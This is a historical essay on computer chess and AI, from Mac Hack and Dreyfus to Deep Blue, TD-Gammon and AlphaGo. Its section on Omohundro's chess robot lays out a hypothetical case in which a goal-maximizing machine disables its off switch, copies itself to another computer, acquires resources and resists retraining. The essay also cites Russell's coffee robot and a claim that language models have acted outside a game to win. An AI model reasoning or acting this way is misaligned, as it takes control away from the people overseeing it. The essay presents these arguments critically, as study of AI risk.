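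Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack, considered 15 moves at each of the first two plies in tournament play and somewhat fewer at deeper plies. It used about fifty heuristics based on his knowledge of chess. It also stored the positions it had examined in a transposition table, so that it did not have to analyse them again when different moves led to them.

In 1967 Mac Hack became the first program to play in human tournaments and the first to earn a rating. It entered four events, winning three games, drawing three and losing twelve. ChessBase puts it at the level of a local club player and credits it with beating a player rated about 1500 and winning a prize for Class D, one of the lower divisions. Mac Hack was rated 1239 in February, and the player it beat was rated 1510. Elo's formula gives the lower-rated player an expected score of about 17 per cent in such a game, so the win was unlikely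 but not astonishing.

### What Dreyfus claimed

Mac Hack's most famous opponent, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, was a much weaker player. RAND had hired him as a consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's work there. According to Brey (2001), he concluded that they had shown that computers could solve certain specific kinds of problem but had learned nothing about intelligence itself. Newell and Simon objected strongly to his report, but RAND released it in 1965.

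Dreyfus rejected the belief that intelligent activities differ only in complexity. If that belief were true, early successes with simple problems would be a first step towards solving harder ones. He divided intelligent activities into four kinds and argued that programmers could deal with only two of them. He placed tic-tac-toe and Nim in one of these two, because a program could work them out completely. He placed chess and Go in a kind that he thought required human abilities.

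One of these abilities was what Dreyfus called fringe consciousness. A strong player feels that something is wrong on one side of the board, or that an attack is possible there, and only then begins to calculate, without first examining the whole board and rejecting most of it. De Groot's experiments, in which masters considered remarkably few positions, fit this description fairly well. Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on activities of this kind would require "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only existing example.

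He therefore made three claims about chess. The first, that existing programs played badly, was true in 1965. The second, that people choose what to calculate by a kind of perception the programs lacked, was a reasonable claim about psychology. The third, which he implied, was that strong chess depends on this ability, so ordinary digital computers would not get very far. He left open the possibility that a machine more like a brain might play well.

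The public argument was mostly about the first claim. *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* reports that in June 1966 a magazine covered Dreyfus's contention that no computer could yet play a decent game of chess, and joked about the child's victory. Researchers responded by arranging a game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack in 1967, which Dreyfus lost. Ensmenger recounts that a newsletter for AI researchers celebrated with a headline to the effect that a child might be able to beat the program, but Dreyfus could not.

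The result settled very little. Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, and Mac Hack was written after the programs he had criticized, so his description of those programs was still correct. A win over one amateur also could not show that Mac Hack saw the board as a person does. The game did show that programs were improving and that an ordinary computer could now beat some adults. Dreyfus's third claim became clearly wrong only in the 1970s, when very fast searching by digital computers began to produce strong chess without anything like fringe consciousness.

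Dreyfus and Simon both assumed that strong chess requires something like human thought. Simon therefore expected a successful program to explain the mind, while Dreyfus doubted that any program would succeed. Programs eventually succeeded by other methods, which showed that the assumption was wrong.

Some of the argument was personal. Papert's 1968 reply included a chapter headed "Liars?", in which he examined whether Simon had hidden the difficulties of chess programming or implied that his prediction had nearly come true. A writer in The New York Review of Books later dismissed most of this old evidence and thought nobody needed to hear about the ten-year-old again, even if the early forecasts had been wildly optimistic.

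### A bet, a report and a poll

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Michie and other researchers later joined the bet. Levy's claim was easier to test than Dreyfus's because it concerned only results, so both sides could accept the answer without agreeing on what intelligence is.

Levy's bet seemed quite safe for the first five years, as chess programs made almost no progress by human standards between 1968 and 1973. In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a review of artificial intelligence research that it had requested from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field.

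Lighthill found the results of about 25 years of work on chess discouraging. He wrote that the best programs played like experienced amateurs and that masters beat them easily. He thought programs had improved only because people had built their knowledge of chess into them, and that the computer had contributed little beyond speed and a reliable memory. He considered this typical of the field, in which general methods failed because the number of possibilities grew too fast, and programs worked by using knowledge that people had supplied about a particular problem.

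His assessment of the programs' strength was fair, even a little generous. His explanation was a poor guide to the next big improvement in chess, which came from removing the human rules about which moves to consider and letting the computer search them all. He was still partly right, because people continued to write the evaluation functions. Ensmenger places the report in the late 1970s and says it reduced funding worldwide, but it came out in 1973 and most directly affected research in Britain.

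Michie, whose Edinburgh laboratory was one of those under review, published a survey in *Nature* the same year. In 1972 he had asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Hardly anyone expected this within ten years. Most answers were divided among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

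He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Even so, most respondents expected success in their field to enrich human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to decline.

The poll was small, and people who chose to work near the field may have been more hopeful about it than other scientists. The answers about takeover also can't be turned into probabilities, because respondents may have meant different things by "substantial" and "negligible". Even so, the figures show, contrary to common impressions of the period, that Simon's ten-year forecast was not typical of what researchers believed by 1972, and that a large minority of these specialists took seriously the possibility that Turing and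 Wiener had raised. They did so although no program of the time could reliably beat a good club player at chess.

### How full-width search won

The first match between two chess programs had already hinted that programs would improve through full-width search. In 1965 McCarthy visited the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, where Alexander Kronrod's group had written a program that used this method. The group challenged him to a match against the program that Kotok and the other students had written. The programs played four games by telegraph over nine months in 1966 and 1967, and the Soviet program won three points to one.

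The Soviet program searched three plies in the first two games, which were drawn, and five plies in the other two, which it won. This suggests that depth mattered, but the match was not a fair comparison of full-width and selective search. McCarthy's program was several years old, nobody was developing it any more, and Greenblatt had already corrected some of its faults in Mac Hack. It also considered only four first moves, a rather extreme form of selective search. Four games could not show how a better selective program would have done.

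Larry Atkin, David Slate and Keith Gorlen, graduate students at Northwestern University in Illinois, began work in 1968 on a program called Chess. Its early versions searched selectively and won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin became dissatisfied with version 3.6 and used a simpler, full-width design from version 4.0. Chess 4.0 won the championship in 1973.

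The new version considered every legal move to a fixed depth and then continued through captures until the position was quiet. This was feasible partly because of iterative deepening, which means searching one ply ahead, then starting again and searching two, then three, and so on until time runs short. With good pruning, each search in chess takes roughly six times as long as the one before, so all the earlier searches together add only about a fifth to the time of the last one (1/6 + 1/36 + 1/216 and so on). The program can also begin each search with the best move from the previous one, which improves the move ordering for alpha-beta pruning. Like Mac Hack, it saved work with a transposition table.

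Full-width search also made programs easier to improve. A selective program with a bad rule for choosing plausible moves could discard a winning move no matter how fast its computer was, while a bad rule for ordering moves in a full-width program only wasted time. Programmers could therefore change one part with less worry that the program would begin to miss something obvious, and they could expect it to play better on a faster computer.

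If each ply takes six times as long to search as the last, a computer must be six times as fast to gain one ply and 36 times as fast to gain two. Ensmenger therefore overstates the gain when he writes that the performance of minimax rose linearly with the speed of the hardware. But computers were improving so quickly that relying on faster hardware was still worthwhile. Programmers could also predict how much it would help, which they could not do with a new idea about chess strategy.

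Chess 4.0 finished second at the first world computer championship in 1974, behind Kaissa, a successor to Kronrod's program. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) counts Kaissa among the landmarks of the period. In 1976 Chess 4.5 won the Class B section of a human tournament in California with a performance rating of 1950. Chess 4.6 won the Minnesota Open in February 1977 with five wins and no losses, and the world computer title later that year. By 1979 the program had won eight of the ten North American championships.

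These victories are an imprecise measure of how much full-width search contributed, because Chess had been winning computer tournaments before the change and ran on some of the fastest machines in the world. (The selective versions won the first championships, though Ensmenger credits them to Chess 4.0.) The stronger evidence is the improvement against people, after several years in which selective programs had hardly improved. Mac Hack was rated 1239 in early 1967, and by 1978 Chess 4.7 was rated 2030 from 31 tournament games. By Elo's formula, a player rated 1239 should score only about one point in a hundred games against one rated 2030.

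### Levy collects

Levy's bet ended with a match against Chess 4.7 in Toronto in the late summer of 1978. The program ran on a computer in Minnesota, and people relayed its moves by telephone. Each side had two hours for its first 40 moves. The time limit mattered because the program had already beaten Levy at blitz chess, where people have too little time to check their calculations.

Levy won the match comfortably, with one loss and one draw. In the drawn game the program reached a winning position, but Levy outplayed it in the endgame, where plans can take many more moves than the program could search. He generally played quietly, avoided complications and let the program weaken its own position. He lost when he tried the Latvian Gambit, a sharp and doubtful opening full of the short-range tactics that suited a full-width search. This was the first time a computer had beaten a master under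 tournament conditions.

Levy had won his bet, but he admitted that the program was "very, very much stronger" than he had thought possible in 1968. Edward Lasker, an older master who had said that computers could not play at master level, took this back in 1978 after losing games to Chess 4.7. Levy's success also depended on knowing how the program worked. Someone who knew only its rating might have played a more natural game and lost more often.

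### Was chess the fruit fly of AI?

Kronrod had to defend his group's use of computer time for chess, and in 1965 he called the game the drosophila, or fruit fly, of artificial intelligence. Fruit flies breed quickly, are easy to keep in laboratories and had helped biologists discover how genes work. Physicists at his institute were not persuaded, and Ensmenger writes that Kronrod eventually lost his position because of their complaints about wasted computer time.

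Ensmenger takes the comparison between chess and the fruit fly more seriously than most people who repeated it. Historians of biology have shown that the fruit fly influenced which questions geneticists asked as well as helping to answer them, so that geneticists studied how traits pass from parents to offspring and neglected how embryos develop. Ensmenger argues that chess had a similar effect on AI. Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and programs that used it played better with every improvement in hardware. Tournaments gave programmers a reason to use whatever won. As a result, he thinks, search crowded out approaches that might have taught researchers more about thinking.

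Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted a program that played for human reasons, but by the late 1970s the leading programmers had given up that aim in order to win. Meanwhile, studies were finding that human players rely heavily on recognizing patterns and look only a short way ahead, so chess programs were becoming less like people as they improved. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if researchers had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910. He wrote that there would be some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

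Researchers used chess strength as a stand-in for intelligence because they could measure it, and many of them then worked to make programs stronger at chess. The same problem arose with the count of open pairs in tic-tac-toe, though there a machine, rather than people, was optimizing the proxy. A high chess rating would have been fairly good evidence in 1958 that someone had learned how to make a machine think, but by 1978 it was mostly evidence of a fast computer and a well-designed search.

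Ensmenger's larger claim, that chess steered AI as a whole, has less support. His evidence comes mainly from people who wrote or criticized chess programs, and he does not show that researchers elsewhere adopted the chess programmers' methods. He himself contrasts minimax with expert systems, programs that advise on subjects such as medicine by applying rules that people have written down. Researchers working on language and machine translation also had their own methods and problems. Much of the field's other work in the 1970s depended on knowledge, which is hard to explain if chess had narrowed the whole field to search.

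Chess also produced more theory than Ensmenger allows. He points out that other researchers had cited a 1973 paper on chess skill by Simon and William Chase more than 981 times. The paper was part of a study of how people remember positions. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, masters could replace most of the pieces, while beginners remembered only a few. When the pieces were placed randomly, the masters lost nearly all of their advantage. Their skill came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces, an idea psychologists later applied to other kinds of expertise. The discovery came from experiments with people, not from faster chess programs.

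Programmers did make some discoveries that were useful beyond chess. Iterative deepening became a standard search method for many kinds of problems, including puzzles with no opponent. Other researchers used chess to study knowledge directly. Barbara Liskov, who wrote programs for chess endings, showed that the instructions in chess books are often closer to a way of judging whether one position improves on another than to a complete procedure for winning. Michie's group continued to study how to represent what people know about endings.

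Chess is even harder to blame for the neglect of learning. Samuel had chosen checkers, a simpler game, and his learning program was still limited by hand-made features and small computers. Choosing a different game would not have removed the hardware limits of the 1970s. Go might have discouraged programmers from relying on search, as Ensmenger suggests, because it has many more moves in each position and its positions are hard to score. But programmers would then have needed another way to judge positions, and nobody at the time knew how to make a machine learn one that was good enough.

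The chess tournaments still affected which methods were worth trying. A programmer who spent a year making the search faster could be fairly sure of searching one ply deeper, but a year spent on a learning method might produce a weaker program, and the programmer would find this out in public at the next championship.

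## Deep Blue and the imagined chess robot, 1978 to 2014

By the late 1970s, chess programmers knew that a faster computer could search deeper, but they had only a rough idea of how much stronger each extra ply made a program. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories set out to measure this. Over the next two decades, faster search led to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion but could only play chess. About ten years later, an imagined chess robot became a standard example in arguments about whether a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous.

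### What one more ply was worth

In 1977 Thompson and his colleague Joe Condon began building Belle, a computer with special circuits for listing moves and scoring positions. It cost $17,000, and by 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*.

Thompson had Belle play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points against the four-ply version, which scored 5½ against the five-ply version. By Elo's formula, these results correspond to gaps of about 240 and 170 rating points. He also ran a larger set of matches between versions that searched from four to nine plies. He estimated that each extra ply was worth about 250 points and each doubling of speed about 100. At those rates, a computer must be about 5.7 times as fast (2^2.5) to search one ply deeper,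 which is close to the usual factor of six.

Matches between near-copies probably exaggerate the gain. The deeper version calculates everything the shallower one does and a little more, while a human opponent may know things that neither takes into account. Thompson also found that the improvement levelled off above about 2000 points, according to *Belle (chess machine)*. Even so, Belle became a master in 1983 and won a $5,000 prize as the first computer to do so. (*Chess and Informatics* instead gives the first master's rating to Cray Blitz, in 1981.)

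The best human players were still far ahead of computers. In Hamburg in 1985, Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once and won every game. He later wrote that the result surprised hardly anyone.

### How Deep Blue played

Deep Blue began at Carnegie Mellon University as ChipTest, which examined about 50,000 positions per second in 1986. In 1988 its successor, Deep Thought, became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Part of the team then moved to IBM. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes what they built there. The first version lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in February 1996, after being tied with him through four games. For the rematch in May 1997, the team more than doubled the number of chess chips. They were otherwise satisfied with the search and spent most of their time on the evaluation function.

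The 1997 machine had 30 processors and 480 chess chips. One processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to the others, which searched a few more plies and passed their positions to the chips. The chips usually searched another four or five plies, followed captures and scored the results. During the match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions per second. A leading program for home computers examined 15,000 to 20,000, according to *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*.

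In three minutes Deep Blue could search every line to about 12 plies. With 35 moves in each position and perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning would leave about 3.7 billion final positions at that depth. Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in that time. Some of the extra search was wasted, because move ordering is never perfect and hundreds of chips can't divide a search efficiently. Much of the rest went into searching selected lines more deeply.

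The designers wanted the program to search some lines more deeply than others because strong human players calculate some lines far beyond any depth a machine could reach on every line. When one move was much better than the alternatives, the program gave that line credit, measured in fractions of a ply. Once a player's credit passed two plies, the program used the excess to search the line more deeply. A credit of 2.5 plies added one ply to the search, and 3.25 added two. Some lines reached about 40 plies.

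This was a partial return to selective search. Bernstein's program had used selection to rule out moves, whereas Deep Blue used it mainly to choose which lines to search more deeply, after searching all of them to a minimum depth. Its designers called that minimum "insurance" against simple errors. They estimated that without the selective part, the full-width search could have gone about two plies deeper.

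The evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features, and people set most of the weights by hand. Chess players like to put a rook on a file, or column, that none of their own pawns block. Deep Blue gave a rook on a blocked file about half the usual bonus if the blocking pawn might soon open the file by capturing something. Campbell and colleagues say this feature was critically important in the second game. Grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and Deep Blue gave some preference to moves that strong players had chosen in a database of 700,000 games.

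Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½. It was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*). The last game took little more than an hour. Six games are too few to establish which player was stronger, but they showed that the machine could compete at world-champion level.

The result also gives a rough check on Thompson's estimate. Deep Blue was almost 800 times as fast as Belle, a gain of nearly ten doublings. At 100 points per doubling, starting from a master's rating of 2200, it should have reached about 3150. Its score against Kasparov, who was rated about 2800, corresponds to a rating of about 2860. Doubling the speed was therefore worth considerably less than 100 points at this level, even with a much better evaluation function.

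### A champion that could do nothing else

After the 1996 match, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his students that it would be many years before a computer could challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he admitted that he had been wrong. He considered Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. It could win a game but could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won.

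McDermott rejected the more popular argument that Deep Blue was not intelligent because it searched blindly and did not understand chess. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must eventually describe small steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as a neuron firing. People also don't know how their own brains choose a move. A grandmaster who recognizes a position may be comparing it with 10,000 others without noticing. He called Deep Blue "a little bit" intelligent.

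This argument is better than the common one because it is based on what the machine can do. It also explains why Deep Blue's victory did not lead directly to machines with other abilities. Nearly everything that made the machine strong, from its move generator to its rules about rooks, was useful only for chess.

John McCarthy disapproved of the direction computer chess had taken. In a draft dedicated to Kronrod, who had called chess the fruit fly of AI, McCarthy (1989) wrote that chess programming had acquired the characteristics "of a sport and of a business". After Deep Blue's victory, he wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997) that play at this level took many millions of times as much computing as a human player needs, which he saw as a measure of how little researchers understood about intelligence.

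McCarthy listed human methods that programmers had abandoned or never mastered. People consider only promising moves. They can reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, while programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and study each separately before combining them. McCarthy imagined chess on an 8-by-32 board. He thought people would play almost as well as before, but programs would not be able to search deeply.

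If each position had four times as many moves, Deep Blue would search about nine plies instead of 12, by the best-case formula for pruning. That is still fairly deep, so the example is less damaging than McCarthy supposed. Deep Blue also extended its search selectively, so its designers had not given up judgement altogether. But McCarthy's complaint about incentives was sound. He proposed tournaments that allowed one second per move on identical machines, so that programmers could win only with better ideas. He suspected that large companies found computer chess easier to justify as publicity than as research.

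### Right answers that nobody could explain

McDermott believed that chess masters could easily read a log of Deep Blue's calculations. Donald Michie, the inventor of the matchbox machine, had come to think that machines were already playing chess in ways that people could not understand. In *The Creative Computer*, Michie and Johnston (1984) based this argument on another of Thompson's programs, which played the endgame of king and queen against king and rook.

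Thompson's program did not search during play. It looked up its moves in a table of all four million positions, which the computer had filled in by working backwards. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Mark every position in which the side with the queen has already won, by checkmate or by winning the rook.
2. Mark every position from which that side can move to a marked one.
3. Mark every position from which all the other side's moves lead to marked ones.
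4. Repeat the last two steps until there are no new positions to mark.

The number of rounds shows how long each win takes. The finished table gives perfect play, as minimax does in tic-tac-toe. The side with the queen wins from almost every starting position, so Thompson had the computer play the side with the rook and delay defeat as long as possible.

At a conference in Toronto in 1977, he invited two international masters to beat it: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the champion of Canada. They had a winning position every time but repeatedly failed to win. Chess players learn to keep the king and rook together in this endgame, but the computer kept separating them. When the masters asked why it made its moves, the only answer was that the moves were in the table.

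Michie and Johnston described two ways a machine could be impossible to follow. A lookup table gives a move without reasons. A program that searches can print every line it examined, but nobody can absorb a tree with millions of branches. Michie and Johnston called the narrow band between these extremes, where a machine uses both memory and calculation on a human scale, the "human window". A machine inside the window works with concepts that people recognize, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, but it does not necessarily play well.

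Deep Blue was outside the human window. As McDermott said, a master could read the line of play it expected and often see its point. But its reason for preferring that line lay in billions of other positions, which no one could review. *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, later used the trade-off between time and memory in chess endgames to suggest what a machine's mental representations would have to be like to count as equivalent to human thought.

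A baffling move is harmless in chess, but Michie and Johnston worried about baffling decisions in air traffic control, air defence and nuclear power, where people supervise the machine and must decide when to overrule it. If a control system suddenly sent flights from the East Coast to Dallas, its supervisors could not tell whether it had found an excellent plan or broken down. If a warning system reported 20 approaching missiles, the officer in charge would need to ask why. Michie and Johnston feared that people might not understand such machines at all, rather than understand them too late, as Wiener had feared.

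They supported this with real failures. In 1979 a stuck valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania set off between 100 and 200 alarms within minutes, and the operators could not tell what was happening. A presidential commission concluded that the operators' mistakes, which it blamed on confusion, had made the accident serious. At a new automated steel mill in the Netherlands, the operators became so unsure of the system that they sometimes left the controls, and output fell below that of older plants. American forces also received three false warnings of a Soviet missile attack within eight months.

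The operators at Three Mile Island had too many signals, and one of the false warnings came from a training tape and another from a faulty component. These cases show that people supervise a system badly when they can't understand it, but none of the systems had found a brilliant solution that people couldn't follow. The evidence about machines that are correct but incomprehensible came from chess. The table's method for that endgame guarantees that its answers are right, so a user can rely on them without an explanation. An air defence system has no such guarantee, so explanations are more important there.

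Michie and Johnston wanted designers to give up some performance to make machines that could explain themselves, and thought this was practical because computers kept getting cheaper. They expected the "ultra-clever machine", which performs well but which no one can understand, to become a danger before I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine did.

### The robot that only plays chess

The imagined chess robot came from Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that very different AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals. At a conference that year, a speaker on military robots joked that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that even a chess robot could be harmful, and that without very careful design it would behave like "a human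 sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

His argument has six steps:

1. The robot chooses the actions that it expects to lead to the most wins at chess.
2. It can predict how events in the world, including events that affect the robot itself, will change the number of games it wins.
3. If someone switches it off, it will win no more games.
4. It therefore expects more wins if it stops people from switching it off, provided that this is possible and doesn't cost too many games.
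5. More computing power and money would also help it win, so it has a reason to get them.
6. Its goal counts only wins, so harm to people does not count against a plan.

Suppose the robot expects to win 10,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is an even chance that its owner will switch it off tomorrow. If it does nothing, it can expect 5,000 wins. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as five games, it can expect 9,995. The robot would prefer the second plan even if it had no fear of death, because surviving lets it win more games, and this makes its interest in survival one of Samuel's subsidiary intentions.

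The designers could subtract 20,000 points for disabling the switch, and the robot would leave it alone. But it could still copy itself to another computer before its owner used the switch, because the penalty doesn't cover copying. Omohundro made a similar point about attempts to stop a machine from improving itself. He said that a capable machine would treat each barrier as a problem to solve, and that blocking one route after another was hopeless.

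Omohundro (2013) developed the example further in *Rational agents have universal drives*. The robot might seek money for chess books and tutors, and could rob banks to get it. If a roboticist kept trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It would also resist any attempt to make it play checkers, since it would then play less chess. Omohundro called such tendencies drives, and said that a machine would act on them unless something explicitly contradicted them. He proposed including cooperative goals from the start and creating laws that restrain machines as they restrain people.

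The steps show that a machine with an ordinary goal could behave this way, but Omohundro made the stronger claim that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would. He relied on a theorem from economics, which says that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it were maximizing some consistent measure of value. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend a fortune travelling in circles. Omohundro expected that a machine able to modify itself would remove such weaknesses and so become more like the chess robot.

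People are a partial counterexample. Their preferences are often inconsistent, yet few lose everything as a result, and many turn down chances to gain power or money. A machine that lost only a little through its inconsistencies would have only a weak reason to remove them. It might even avoid becoming a strict maximizer, because that could mean losing something it valued but could not yet define. The stronger claim therefore depends on how designers build the machine and how much competition it faces.

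### Predicting the winner without the moves

Omohundro's argument concerns what the robot would try to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, used chess to explain why people might not be able to stop a machine that planned better than they did. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he observed that a weak player can't predict Kasparov's next move but can predict that Kasparov will win. The weak player knows Kasparov's goal and has good reason to believe he can achieve it. Similarly, a visitor to a strange city may not know which turns a friend will take on the way to the airport, but can be confident that the friend will get there.

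A player who could predict every one of Kasparov's moves could make those moves and play as well as Kasparov, so a weaker player can't predict them all. Being unable to think of a way for a stronger opponent to win is therefore very little evidence that the opponent won't.

This kind of unpredictability differs from randomness. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) describes a computer that chooses moves at random, giving each move the estimated probability that Kasparov would make it. The computer would play much worse than Kasparov because it would sometimes choose dreadful moves. Yudkowsky adds that a surprising move by a superior player should make the other player more confident of losing. One reader pointed out that a surprising move by a random player has the opposite effect. Surprise is therefore a bad sign only if there is already evidence that the opponent is stronger.

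Another reader objected that this was unremarkable, since a thermostat also makes a room's temperature predictable although nobody can say when the heating will come on. The comparison is fair, and it makes the idea less mysterious without weakening it. But the prediction works only when people know the goal, as they do with Kasparov at the chessboard. They may be wrong about the goal of a machine that acts in the wider world.

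The philosopher Nick Bostrom used game programs as evidence about how AI might develop. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a table of about a dozen games. Programs already surpassed all people at checkers, backgammon, Othello, chess and Scrabble, but were only very strong amateurs at Go. Bostrom thought they might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. (They needed less than three years.)

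Bostrom noted that people had once expected a chess champion to need general intelligence, but a fairly simple algorithm was enough. He was tempted to speculate that general reasoning, or the ability to write programs, might also have a simple solution. The record gives this only limited support. Chess was easier than people expected because a narrow method worked, and general reasoning can't rely on a narrow method. The table better supports the more modest claim that programs do not stop improving when they reach the level of the best people.

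### Why Deep Blue did not resist

Deep Blue played to win, but no one had to worry that it would resist being unplugged. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that Omohundro's chess example is impossible by definition. Designers define a chess program's goal within a search space, the set of possibilities the program can consider. That space is the game of chess, and the goal has no meaning outside it. More computing power would let the program search more chess positions, but would not lead it to consider stopping its operator.

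This is correct about Deep Blue. Its circuits could list only legal chess moves, so no branch of its game tree contained a power switch. The clock was the one thing off the board that it responded to. If its best move suddenly looked much worse, it could take extra time, up to about a third of what remained. Its programmers had written that rule in advance, and the search never evaluated other ways of getting more time.

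Three things separate Deep Blue from the imagined robot:

| | Deep Blue | Omohundro's robot |
|---|---|---|
| What it can represent | positions on the board | the board, itself, its owner and the power switch |
| What it can choose | legal chess moves | anything its body or connections allow |
| What its goal depends on | the score of the current game | all the games it will ever win |

The argument requires a robot that understands its power switch, can act outside the game, and has a goal that extends to future games. A machine that understood the switch but could choose only chess moves would have no way to protect it. A robot with arms and a full picture of the room would have no reason to protect the switch if its goal were only to choose the best move in the current position, because future games would add nothing to its score. Omohundro (2016) wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*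 that a nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, and was surprised that audiences got angry about it.

Omohundro's defenders can reply that he never meant a program like Deep Blue. In the 2008 talk he defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world to accomplish a goal. The blog post's author accepts that a chess program with a wider range of actions, such as a military drone that learns chess and kills its opponent, could behave as Omohundro describes. So the two sides agree about what would happen if designers added the missing capabilities. The author thinks that assuming them begs the question, while defenders answer that designers will add them because they make machines useful. A robot that fetches coffee, for example, has to know about more than coffee to do its job. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* repeats Stuart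 Russell's example of such a robot disabling its own off switch so that nothing can stop it from fetching coffee.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) likewise grants that a beginner playing a strong chess program knows it won't reach out and upset the board. But every game-playing computer is also a physical object in a world much more complicated than the game. How far a machine can act outside the game depends on what it can represent and do, and its designers may not always know that limit. Language models, trained on far more than chess, have since acted outside the game to win at chess.

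A different objection is that even a machine in the wider world need not care about survival. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* holds that the argument for a survival drive treats AI too much like a product of evolution, and that people can give properly designed systems goals that are conditional and under outside control. The comparison with evolution misses Omohundro's reasoning, which does not depend on the robot having an evolved instinct. The point about conditional goals is more serious because, if it is right, the robot need not count every future win.

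Designers might, for example, tell the robot to win as many games as possible until its owner says stop. Wins after the command would be worth nothing, so the robot would have no reason to resist after hearing it, but it would still have a reason to keep its owner from saying stop.

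## Programs that taught themselves, from backgammon to mathematics, 1992 to 2026

People chose Deep Blue's 8,000 features and set most of their weights by hand. While IBM was still building it, Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at the company, wrote a backgammon program that learned to judge positions by playing against itself. His success had little effect on the best chess programs for more than twenty years. Then self-play produced the strongest programs in Go and chess, and a related kind of training helped language models solve famous problems in mathematics. Each success revived the old question of how much people can infer about a machine's other abilities from its skill at one difficult task.

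### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is hard to search because players roll dice before every move. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, so each turn multiplies the possibilities by about 400. A program therefore needs accurate evaluation of positions more than a deep search.

Tesauro used a neural network that took in a position and estimated the chance of winning from it. In the simplest version, the program tried every legal play for its roll and chose the one that led to the highest estimate. The network started with random weights, and its early games could last for thousands of moves. It learned by a method that Richard Sutton of GTE Laboratories had devised, called temporal-difference learning. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the weights after each move:

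Δw = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y_k, summed over the positions k = 1 to t

Y_t is the network's estimate at move t, and Y_{t+1} is its estimate one move later. The term ∇Y_k measures how much a small increase in each weight would have raised the estimate for position k. The learning rate α keeps each change small, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the correction applies to earlier positions.

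Suppose the network estimates the chance of winning at 0.60 and, one move later, at 0.70. The earlier estimate was apparently 0.10 too low, so the rule changes the weights to raise it. If λ is 0.7, the position before that gets 70 per cent of the same correction, the one before that 49 per cent, and so on. Samuel's checkers program did something close to this with delta, but at the end of a game Tesauro's rule replaces the next estimate with the real result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. A network therefore could not satisfy the rule by giving every position the same score, as Samuel had feared a program might.

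With only the raw board as input, the network became about as good as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from experts' moves. To make it stronger, he gave it some of that program's hand-designed features, so TD-Gammon did not learn everything from its own play. Version 2.1, trained on 1.5 million games against itself, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. In 1998 the program lost a 100-game series to the world champion by eight points, according to *TD-Gammon*. Experts adopted some of its openings. With a roll of 4-1, for instance, most had been leaving a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong point, while TD-Gammon moved one of its rearmost pieces.

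Other programmers tried similar methods in chess and Go, with much weaker results. Backgammon suits self-play unusually well. The dice take a program into positions it would not otherwise reach, so it does not keep repeating the same few games. Even random play eventually produces a winner. The chance of winning also tends to change gradually from one position to a similar one, whereas in chess, moving one pawn one square can turn a win into a loss.

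### AlphaGo and move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and a stone's value depends on the stones around it. *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the failure to find successful rules of thumb for scoring positions to the game's subtlety.

From 2006 the best Go programs judged a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting how often each side won, instead of using scoring rules. They spent more of these games on moves that were doing well. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, made programs as good as strong amateurs. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, then added two kinds of neural network, one to suggest moves and the other to predict the winner.

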